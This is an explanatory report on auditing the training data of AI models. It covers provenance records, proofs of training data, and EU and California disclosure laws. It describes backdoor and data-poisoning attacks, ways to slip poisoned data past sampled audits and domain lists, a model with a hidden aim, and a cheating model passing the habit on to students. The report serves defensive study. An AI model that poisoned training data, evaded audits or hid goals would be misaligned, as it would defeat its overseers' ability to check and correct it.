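An influence audit usually needs a trained model, access to its weights and training data, and a specific behaviour to trace. These requirements are reasonable after an incident. A developer whose model has started to give dangerous medical advice can collect the bad answers, score the training examples for their influence on those answers, read the few hundred with the highest scores and retrain without the suspicious ones. If this reduces the bad advice more than removing the same number of random examples does, the developer has direct evidence that the suspicious examples helped cause it. If not, the scores were misleading and the developer has to keep looking.

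Someone who wants to check whether a dataset is safe before using it has no incident to trace back. They can score the data only for behaviours they think of, and some examples will rank highest even if the dataset is harmless. A low score doesn't show that an example is safe either. In the bad-advice study, models trained only on the least influential examples still became misaligned.

Some researchers are trying to trace behaviours without having to name them first. Kowal and colleagues planted a backdoor in a very small language model and looked for internal features that appeared only after fine-tuning. By tracing those features to the training data, they could reliably identify the examples that had created the backdoor, without needing to know its trigger. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents an unsupervised method for discovering hidden traits in a teacher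 model's outputs, and reports that the method prevents those traits from passing to the student model without harming the student's performance on its task.

A developer that wants its training data cleared also has a motive to choose a method likely to clear it. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that people acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim about the data and ignore negative results from others. An auditor can make this harder by setting the behaviours to be traced, the methods and the number of retraining runs before anyone calculates a score.

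## Recording where training data came from

A provenance record follows an example forward from when someone creates or collects it, whereas attribution works back from a trained model to the data. An auditor can use the record to check who or what made the example and whether it has changed since, instead of judging whether it looks harmless.

These questions can have clear answers even when people can't find the problem by inspecting the data. The annotators who missed most of the subtly altered pictures could have detected every change by comparing a digital fingerprint of each picture with the original's. A log of the teacher model's system prompt would show its preference for owls, so no one would need to study the numbers.

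### The parts of a provenance record

The fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, a short code that a program computes from a file. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same code. A hash shows only whether the file has changed since the hash was computed, so a picture that was already poisoned by then will still match.

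A digital signature shows who vouches for a file. The signer computes it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI and other agencies in four countries, advises developers to sign their original data and to have anyone who later revises it sign the new version. It also advises them to keep this history in an append-only ledger, which accepts new entries but does not let anyone edit old ones unnoticed.

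Content credentials attach a signed record to a single file, such as a photograph. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) developed the standard for these credentials. Its *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non Synthetic Content* (2026) explains how to use them to distinguish camera images from generated ones, and its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* applies the credentials to training datasets, models and fine-tuning. C2PA (2025) cautions that a credential does not establish whether the provenance information is true, and that people sometimes modify a file without updating its record.

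A lineage record covers a whole dataset or model. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes recording the hash and version of each dataset, the rules for sampling from it, the training code, the software environment, the random seeds and the training logs. The developer signs this record together with the hash of the finished model, so nobody can pass the record off as that of a different model. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a system that produces a similar record automatically during training, though the prototype handles only simple prediction tasks on tables and images.

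Synthetic data needs more detailed records because, according to *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution* (2026), it has two histories: how an item was generated and how it affected a model. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), which describes a tool for generating synthetic data, adds that developers select this data as well as generate it, and recommends keeping the prompts, model names, validation scores and rejected examples.

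### One example from teacher to training run

Suppose a developer asks a teacher model to continue the sequence 145, 267, 389, and the teacher writes 412, 533, 654. The table shows what a thorough developer would log while using this answer to train a student model.

| Step | What the developer logs | What an auditor could check later |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the teacher | Hash of its weights, the model it was built from, its own training data | Whether anyone has tested this exact model for unwanted traits |
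| Send the request | System prompt, request, sampling settings | Whether the prompt gave the teacher a trait |
| Receive the answer | Full text, its hash, a signature | Whether the text has changed |
| Filter the answers | Filter rules, judge model and its prompt, scores, rejected answers | Whether the selection favoured a trait |
| Assemble the dataset | Version number, hash of every example | Whether this example belongs to the declared dataset |
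| Train the student | Order of examples, seed, code, starting and final weights | Whether rerunning part of the training gives the same result |

If the teacher's system prompt contained an instruction to love owls, the auditor would find it in the second row. If the teacher had acquired the preference through fine-tuning, its prompt would look harmless and the auditor would have to check the teacher's own training data. The developer should log the hash of the teacher's weights as well as its name, because a provider can serve a new model under an old name.

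The log also makes other kinds of audit easier. An auditor with access to the teacher could send it the same requests without the suspicious prompt. This would produce the closely matched control data that a training-effect test needs and outsiders usually lack. The log also records which model generated the data, and methods such as SALVE work best with that model. With the rejected answers, an auditor could look for a trait that came from how answers were selected, as it did in the preference data that Hu and colleagues studied.

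All of this depends on the developer keeping the log honestly. A signature proves who made an entry, but a developer can sign a false one.

### Proving which data went into a model

Several research groups have tried to make false logs detectable. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a proof of training data as a procedure that lets a developer convince an auditor of which data produced a set of weights. The developer hands over the data, code and training checkpoints, and the auditor makes three kinds of check.

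The first concerns the random seed, which the developer must compute from the data:

s = H( H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(d_a), r )

Here H is a hash function, d₁ to d_a are the training examples, and r is a short number that the developer may choose. Changing any example changes the seed, which changes the starting weights and the order of training. A developer therefore cannot easily invent a second dataset that fits the same checkpoints, or arrange the examples in a harmful order.

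The second check relies on memorisation. For an example d and a checkpoint with weights W, Choi and colleagues calculate

M(d, W) = average loss on examples kept out of training − loss on d

A high value means the model predicts d better than comparable text it was not trained on. In the experiments, the average value for a batch of data peaked at the checkpoint saved just after the model trained on it, then slowly fell. If the declared data shows no such peak, the developer probably did not use it at that point in training.

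For the third check, the auditor repeats the training between two checkpoints and compares the result with the developer's weights. Small differences between processors make an exact match unlikely, so the auditor must allow some error. *OVIG* (2026) describes a later method that compares gradients instead and sets its tolerance from the variation between honest runs.

The first two checks use about 1.3% as much computation as the original training when the auditor samples 1% of the data. Retraining adds to this. The main experiments used a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, and the checks detected several ways of faking a transcript, including made-up checkpoints and false claims to have used more data.

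Secretly added data is harder to find, because the auditor cannot test memorisation of examples they don't know about. Retraining the affected part of the run exposed additions as small as 5%, but Choi and colleagues say their method would miss a modest amount of data added in a few places, and so cannot yet detect backdoors. The method also does not cover reinforcement learning, where the data does not exist in advance. It requires the auditor to see the developer's confidential data and weights.

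In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) address the problem of added data by recording every update to the weights. Each entry contains compact fingerprints of the data and of the model before and after the update, and a signature links it to the previous entry. The system replays a random 1% of updates to check that the declared data produces the recorded change. Someone can later query the record to find out whether the run used a particular example. With this recording, training a model with 2 billion weights took at most 1.19 times as long and needed at most 1.11 times as much memory.

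If undeclared data affects k updates and the system replays each update with 1% probability, the chance of catching at least one is roughly 1 − 0.99ᵏ. Spreading 250 poisoned documents over 250 updates would give a 92% chance of detection, but packing them into five updates would reduce it to about 5%. Liu and Sharma spread their simulated attacks evenly through training, so their near-certain detection rates may not hold for a concentrated attack. The practical version also assumes that the developer cannot tamper with a disguised program that signs the entries.

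Zero-knowledge proofs can give stronger guarantees by letting a developer prove mathematically that a computation followed stated rules, without revealing private inputs such as the training data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which a developer commits to a dataset and a model, proves that the model was trained on that dataset, and later answers auditors' questions about them. An auditor might, for example, ask how many examples came from a certain teacher, if the committed data recorded it.

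The obstacle is the time it takes to produce a proof. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that proving one LoRA step takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that rate, a fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps that took a few minutes would need between 34 and 69 hours of proving. Checking a finished proof takes little computation.

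A newer system, *zkLLMPoT* (2026), proves that a model reaches a claimed score on text chosen by the auditor, rather than proving every training step. The work required does not grow with the length of training. Xia and colleagues list a time of 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights. But a good score on some text doesn't show which data the model trained on, so this proof cannot replace a record of the dataset.

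Even a perfect proof of training data shows only that the developer used the declared dataset. If that dataset contains 250 poisoned documents, a developer who declares it honestly will still pass every check. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) similarly argues that verifying the training means little without credible claims about the data.

### How complete the records are

Most public records fall far short of the log in the example. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), an audit by a research group of the same name, traced the origins and licences of 1,858 widely used fine-tuning datasets, partly by hand. More than 70% of the datasets omitted some licensing information, and about half had errors in the licensing information they gave, according to MIT's *Transparency is often lacking in datasets used to train large language models*.

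Records for models are even less complete. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examined the metadata of all 1.92 million models that were on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, in August 2025. Only 7.1% named a training dataset and 29.6% named the model they were built from, so an auditor who relied on these fields would usually find neither. Some of the other models may describe their data elsewhere on the page, and a model trained from scratch has no base model to name.

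Information also disappears as people build on each other's work. Jewitt and colleagues found that only 27.59% of the models trained on datasets with a full licence and copyright notice kept the notice. They were studying legal compliance, but a developer who drops a copyright notice probably does not pass on a teacher's system prompt either.

Popular models are better documented, though less so than they used to be. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) examined the most popular models on Hugging Face and found that the share of downloads going to models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. These figures cover only models that anyone can download, so they don't measure what records companies keep privately.

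### Data that changes after someone lists it

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the pictures separately. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) showed that an attacker can buy expired domains on such a list and replace the pictures. This is called split-view poisoning because the person who compiled the list and the developer who uses it see different data. According to the NSA guidance, an attacker can often buy enough of a dataset to poison it for about $1,000, and in one case for $60.

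Hashes largely solve this problem if the dataset's compiler records one for each picture and the developer discards any download that doesn't match. The developer will also lose pictures that someone has merely resized or compressed.

Wikipedia has a different weakness: it publishes copies of its pages at known times, so an attacker can make an edit just before a copy is taken, leaving editors little time to correct it. The guidance cites an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. A hash of the published copy would not reveal the bad edits, because it only shows whether the copy has changed since it was hashed. Delaying the copy until editors have reviewed recent changes would help, but the guidance notes that they may still miss subtle edits that look valid to people but affect machines.

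General web crawls are harder to verify because there is no trusted original to hash. The guidance suggests accepting a picture and its caption only if they appear together on many websites. It advises organisations not to use web-crawled data for now if they cannot check it properly.

### Trusted sources and unrelated models

The guidance also advises developers to consider requiring suppliers to certify that their data contains no known compromised material. A supplier could honestly certify the numbers generated by the teacher model if nobody had noticed its preference for owls. Anthropic gives a more worrying example, in which a model that cheats on its tasks could write reasoning that looks harmless, and student models trained on that reasoning might learn to cheat.

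Testing the source helps, and would have helped with the sycophantic model that wrote much of OLMo 3's preference data, but it may not be enough. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained teacher models on documents that expressed a preference for bears. When the preference was stated at the beginning of each document instead of the end, the teachers were about as biased, but their students acquired much less of the bias. An auditor who measured only the teachers' preferences would not have predicted this difference, so the record should include the teacher's own training data.

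A developer could reduce the risk, but not remove it, by refusing data from models related to the student, since traits pass most easily between copies of the same model. Tang and colleagues counted how often a student trained on a biased teacher's numbers preferred the target animal more than every control student did. With small Pythia models, this happened in 97% of runs when teacher and student were the same model. It happened in 14% of runs between the Pythia and OLMo families, which differ in architecture. The typical increase in these successful runs was 35.3 percentage points for the same model and 2.5 between families. Refusing related data would also be hard to enforce, because so few models have a named parent.

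### Origin and effect

*Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (2026) argues that knowing where a generated example came from is not enough to tell whether keeping or removing it would improve a later model. The same is true of text that people wrote. A developer could trace every outdated bird name to a page in a 19th-century book, confirm that each hash matches and prove that the model trained on exactly that list, and the model might still take on a 19th-century persona.

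## Laws that require disclosure of training data

Developers usually keep detailed provenance records to themselves. The European Union and California now require them to publish summaries of their training data, so outsiders can learn roughly where a model's data came from. Neither law makes developers publish the training examples themselves. Lawmakers were thinking mostly about copyright, privacy and consumer information, and a summary that serves those purposes may be of little use to someone checking whether a model is safe.

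### The EU's public summary

The current text of the EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish "a sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train it (European Commission, *Article 53*). These models include the large language models behind ChatGPT and Gemini. Providers must follow an official template, which the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) explains. The summary covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning, but the level of detail depends on the kind of data.

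| Kind of data | What the provider must publish |
|---|---|
| Large public datasets | Their names |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Limited information |
| Other private datasets | Their names if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Scraped web pages | The crawlers, the collection period, the types of content, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content |
| Data from the provider's users | Minimal information |
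| Synthetic data | The name of any general-purpose model on the market that generated it, or information about any other model that did |

Small companies can list the top 5% of domains or the top 1,000 instead. Providers give the amount of text, images and other material only in three very broad ranges. They don't have to disclose the exact mix of sources or name individual works.

According to the notice, the summary should help copyright holders enforce their rights, help people exercise their data-protection rights, and let companies that build on a model judge how diverse its data is. It may also help researchers evaluate the risks associated with the data, which is the purpose closest to a safety audit. The models used to generate synthetic data are named mainly for commercial reasons, so that users and companies can see how others have used their data and models and avoid becoming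 locked in to one provider.

Regulators can get more information than the public can. Article 53 also requires providers to keep technical documentation on training and testing, and to give it to the Commission's AI Office or national authorities on request. Confidentiality rules protect any trade secrets in it. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation requirement unless their models pose systemic risks, but they still have to publish the summary.

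The duty to publish a summary of training data began on 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. A provider that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. PYMNTS's *EU Publishes Mandatory Template for Disclosing AI Training Data* (2025) reports that providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models in use before August 2025, so a missing summary for an older model is not yet a breach.

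The AI Office may check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but it will not check whether particular content was used in training. An auditor should therefore treat a published summary as the provider's own account, although the provider can be penalized for getting it wrong.

### Data governance for high-risk systems

Article 10 of the AI Act covers the data behind high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications. It sets rules for how providers manage their data but does not require them to publish anything about it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, describes part of this duty as having practices to detect, prevent and correct biases that could endanger people's health and safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The original 2024 version of the article also requires datasets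 to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors.

Inspection works well for much of this. Someone reading a set of past job applications can count how many came from women and check whether the recorded outcomes are right. But subtly poisoned photographs with correct labels could meet the same criteria, because nothing about them looks like an error or an imbalance.

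The 2024 text of Article 74 gives national authorities, but not the public, access to the training datasets themselves. The high-risk rules are the only ones discussed here that clearly let an outsider examine the examples, although a regulator would still have to decide what to do with them.

The 2026 amendments postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. The main reasons were delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national oversight. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one of the planned standards, on quality management.

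### California's AB 2013

California's legislature passed AB 2013 in 2024 and made small changes to it in 2025. The amended text, which appears in AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*, requires developers of generative AI to post documentation of their training data on their websites. The law covers systems released since the start of 2022, including free ones. The first deadline was 1 January 2026, and developers must post documentation again before each new release or substantial modification.

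The documentation has to cover 12 topics. Among other things, developers must:

- name the sources or owners of the datasets
- describe the types of data and give the number of data points, which can be a range
- state whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information
- explain any cleaning or other changes they made, and why
- give the dates of collection and first use
- disclose whether they used synthetic data.

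California's law is weaker than the EU template on synthetic data, because a developer need not name the model that generated it. But it may cover more fine-tuning. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that a modification counts as substantial if it materially changes what a system does or how well it performs, including through fine-tuning. In the EU, someone who fine-tunes another company's model has to publish a summary only if the change is large enough to make them the provider of the resulting model. Fine-tuning on the small datasets that changed models' behaviour in experiments could easily fall below that threshold.

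The law's main sponsor, Jacqui Irwin, wanted consumers to be able to decide whether to trust a system, according to Perkins Coie's *AB 2013*. The law exempts systems used only for security or for operating aircraft, and defence systems available only to federal bodies.

Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) notes that the law requires a "high-level" summary without defining the term, and has no compliance mechanism of its own. The state would probably have to sue under its general unfair competition law, and its Justice Department has requested money to monitor and enforce the disclosure requirement.

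xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, is challenging the law in court. It argues that California is forcing it to speak about how it builds its product, that the law is too vague, and that making it reveal trade secrets would be an unconstitutional taking of property. A district judge refused to block the law on 4 March 2026, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard xAI's appeal against that refusal on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later. The duty to disclose remains in force in the meantime, and no court has finally settled the constitutional questions.

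### What developers have published

The first California disclosures are very general. OpenAI's disclosure groups the data for all its systems into public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, so a reader cannot tell which sources went into a particular model. It gives the start of collection as around 2018. xAI's disclosure also names broad groups, such as public internet data and third-party material.

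Popular AI considers what an illustrator could learn about whether Grok trained on one of their drawings. A summary might give them the name of a dataset and a collection period to investigate, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works. A summary would be even less useful to a safety auditor looking for 250 poisoned documents or one file of number sequences.

These disclosures may still meet the legal standard, since nobody has settled how much detail "high-level" requires. At the November hearing, one judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand such information ends.

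There is little independent evidence on whether the laws have made developers more open. Longpre and colleagues found that disclosure declined among popular Hugging Face models, but the decline covers mostly years before either law took effect, and their figures exclude models that companies do not release.

### What disclosure would have revealed

Developers could disclose much more than these laws require. They could publish a full list of sources, naming every website, dataset, supplier and model used to generate data, or go further and release the dataset itself. The table gives a rough judgement of what each level of disclosure would reveal about the kinds of harmful data that researchers have studied.

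| Training data | Public summary | Full list of sources | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents about biological threats | Unlikely to show them | A lead, if a source specialises in them | Yes, with a good search |
| Insecure code, outdated bird names | No | Perhaps a lead | The content, but not its effect |
| Subtly poisoned photographs with correct labels | No | Only if the source is already suspect | Rarely by looking, sometimes with a filter |
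| 250 poisoned documents in a large corpus | No | Only if the source is already suspect | Unlikely from a random sample, easier after an incident |
| Number sequences from an owl-loving teacher | In the EU, perhaps the teacher's name | The teacher's name | Not by reading |
| Neutral answers from a sycophantic model | In the EU, perhaps the model's name | The model's name | Not from the text alone |
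| Ordinary examples in a harmful order | No | No | No, without the training logs |

Some datasets with very different effects would produce the same summary. For example, half of the preference data for OLMo 3 pairs the answers of two models. Training on that half made a model sycophantic, but swapping the preferred and rejected answers almost eliminated the effect. Both versions have the same sources, models and amount of text. Even a full list of sources would not distinguish them unless it recorded which model wrote the preferred answers.

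The number sequences are a similar case. A developer could use the same teacher model with and without the prompt about owls, and an honest summary would name that model both times. Knowing the name would let an outsider test the teacher for unwanted traits, or check whether it is related to the student, since traits pass most easily between copies of the same model. Neither test would reveal an instruction that the developer gave the teacher while it was generating the data. To find such an instruction, an auditor needs a provenance record that includes the prompts.

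The EU's list of domain names could help inspectors find poisoned web pages, but an attacker could avoid it. Suppose a provider scrapes a million domains and lists the largest 100,000. If most sites contributed only a few pages, a site where an attacker put 250 documents might make the list. Spreading the documents over 250 small sites would keep all of those sites off the list. The list also doesn't show what was on a site when the provider copied it. If an attacker had bought an expired domain and replaced its pictures, the same name would appear on the list.

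Summaries also omit proportions, which can matter. Draganov and colleagues found that the strength of the hidden preferences they studied depended on the share of poisoned examples in the data. If a teacher's answers made up 1% of one provider's data and 40% of another's, the two providers could publish identical summaries.

Publishing the full dataset would let outsiders train models on it and measure the effect, as well as read it. Training works as a test even when the text looks harmless. But outsiders would also need a suitable starting model and the training settings, and most could not afford to repeat a pretraining run.

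### The case for publishing and the objections

The best argument for disclosure is that outsiders find things that developers miss. Two research groups studied the preference data for OLMo 3 because the developer had made it public. One traced the model's sycophancy to the choice of models that wrote the answers, and the other found examples that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests. Neither group could have found these problems from a paragraph stating that the developer used synthetic data.

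Even a short summary of training data can support a legal claim. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the summary will help rights holders judge what types of content a provider used and whether the provider met the legal conditions for mining text and data. The Commission also recommends, but does not require, that providers tell rights holders on request whether they scraped a particular domain missing from the published list.

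A dated summary may become more useful later, if researchers discover that someone poisoned a public dataset. Anyone can then look up which developers named that dataset and ask whether they used the affected version. Finding the problem before release would be much better, but the summary could still shorten an investigation considerably.

Developers object mainly that disclosure helps their competitors. In its court filings, xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. California replies that it asks only for high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish. The state also argues that the information lets people compare systems and see where biases or limitations might come from. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that California considers this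 transparency an important governmental interest.

xAI's objection is more convincing for detailed records than for summaries like the ones that companies have published so far. A competitor learns little from the fact that a developer used public web pages and licensed data. It could learn a lot from the exact proportions, the filtering rules or the prompts used to generate synthetic examples, which are also among the most useful things for a safety auditor to know. The EU template leaves out the precise way in which providers curate their data, partly to protect this kind of information.

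Security is another reason to limit publication. An attacker could use a complete list of web sources to choose which domains to buy or which pages to edit before the next crawl. Publishing every example could also spread private information, illegal images or instructions for making weapons, and could infringe the copyrights that the EU law is meant to protect. These are good reasons not to put a full dataset online, but a developer could still show it to an auditor under strict confidentiality.

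### Testing and outside auditors

Some rules concern the model instead of its training data. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by testing how they respond to deliberate attacks. Such a test could detect a harmful effect even if the training data looked harmless, but only if the tester thought to look for it. Article 55 does not itself require the tester to be independent of the provider.

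In the United States, six companies have promised to bring in outsiders. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, now listed under SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
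2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees all this and receives the auditors' reports.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements, although President Trump called it morally binding. Its signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which might eventually become law.

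Under dates set with the White House on 3 December, each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for its controls by 31 January 2027, according to the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies also aim to have the board committees meet by 31 January. In *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, Stan (2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

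The auditors may therefore start a month before there are minimum standards to audit the companies against. Under the accord, their task is to assess whether a company's controls are working, which is narrower than the phrase "monitor model safety" in the White House statement suggests. An auditor could confirm that a company runs its filters and follows its monitoring procedures without testing what a particular dataset does to a model. The published terms, as described in these reports, do not specify what access to training data or training runs an auditor will get.

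The access auditors get will largely determine what they can find. In Anthropic's auditing game, only the teams with access to the model's weights and training data found its hidden aim. The experiments suggest that auditors would need different kinds of access to answer different questions.

| What the auditor wants to know | What the developer would need to provide |
|---|---|
| Does the dataset contain known hazards? | A searchable copy of all the data, with its sources and any rejected examples |
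| Does a fine-tuning dataset cause an unwanted trait? | The starting weights, training code and settings, a closely matched control dataset, and enough computing for about five runs on each |
| Does synthetic data carry a trait that nobody has named? | The weights of the model that generated it, and the prompts |
| Did the model train on the declared data? | Checkpoints, training logs, and the means to rerun parts of the training |
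| Does the finished model misbehave? | Access to the model and its internal activations, with realistic prompts and tools |

A developer can provide most of this without publishing anything, by letting auditors work on its own computers. This would answer much of the objection about trade secrets, but the developer would control what the auditors see. An auditor could ask for hashes of every dataset at the start of a training run and choose which parts of the run to retrain only after it has finished, so the developer would not know in advance which parts of its records the auditor would check.

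Timing matters most for pretraining, because an auditor cannot simply repeat the run. An auditor who arrives after the run can work only with the checkpoints and logs the developer kept. An auditor hired before it starts can specify which checkpoints and logs to save, and can set aside suspicious parts of the data for small training tests while that data is still easy to remove.
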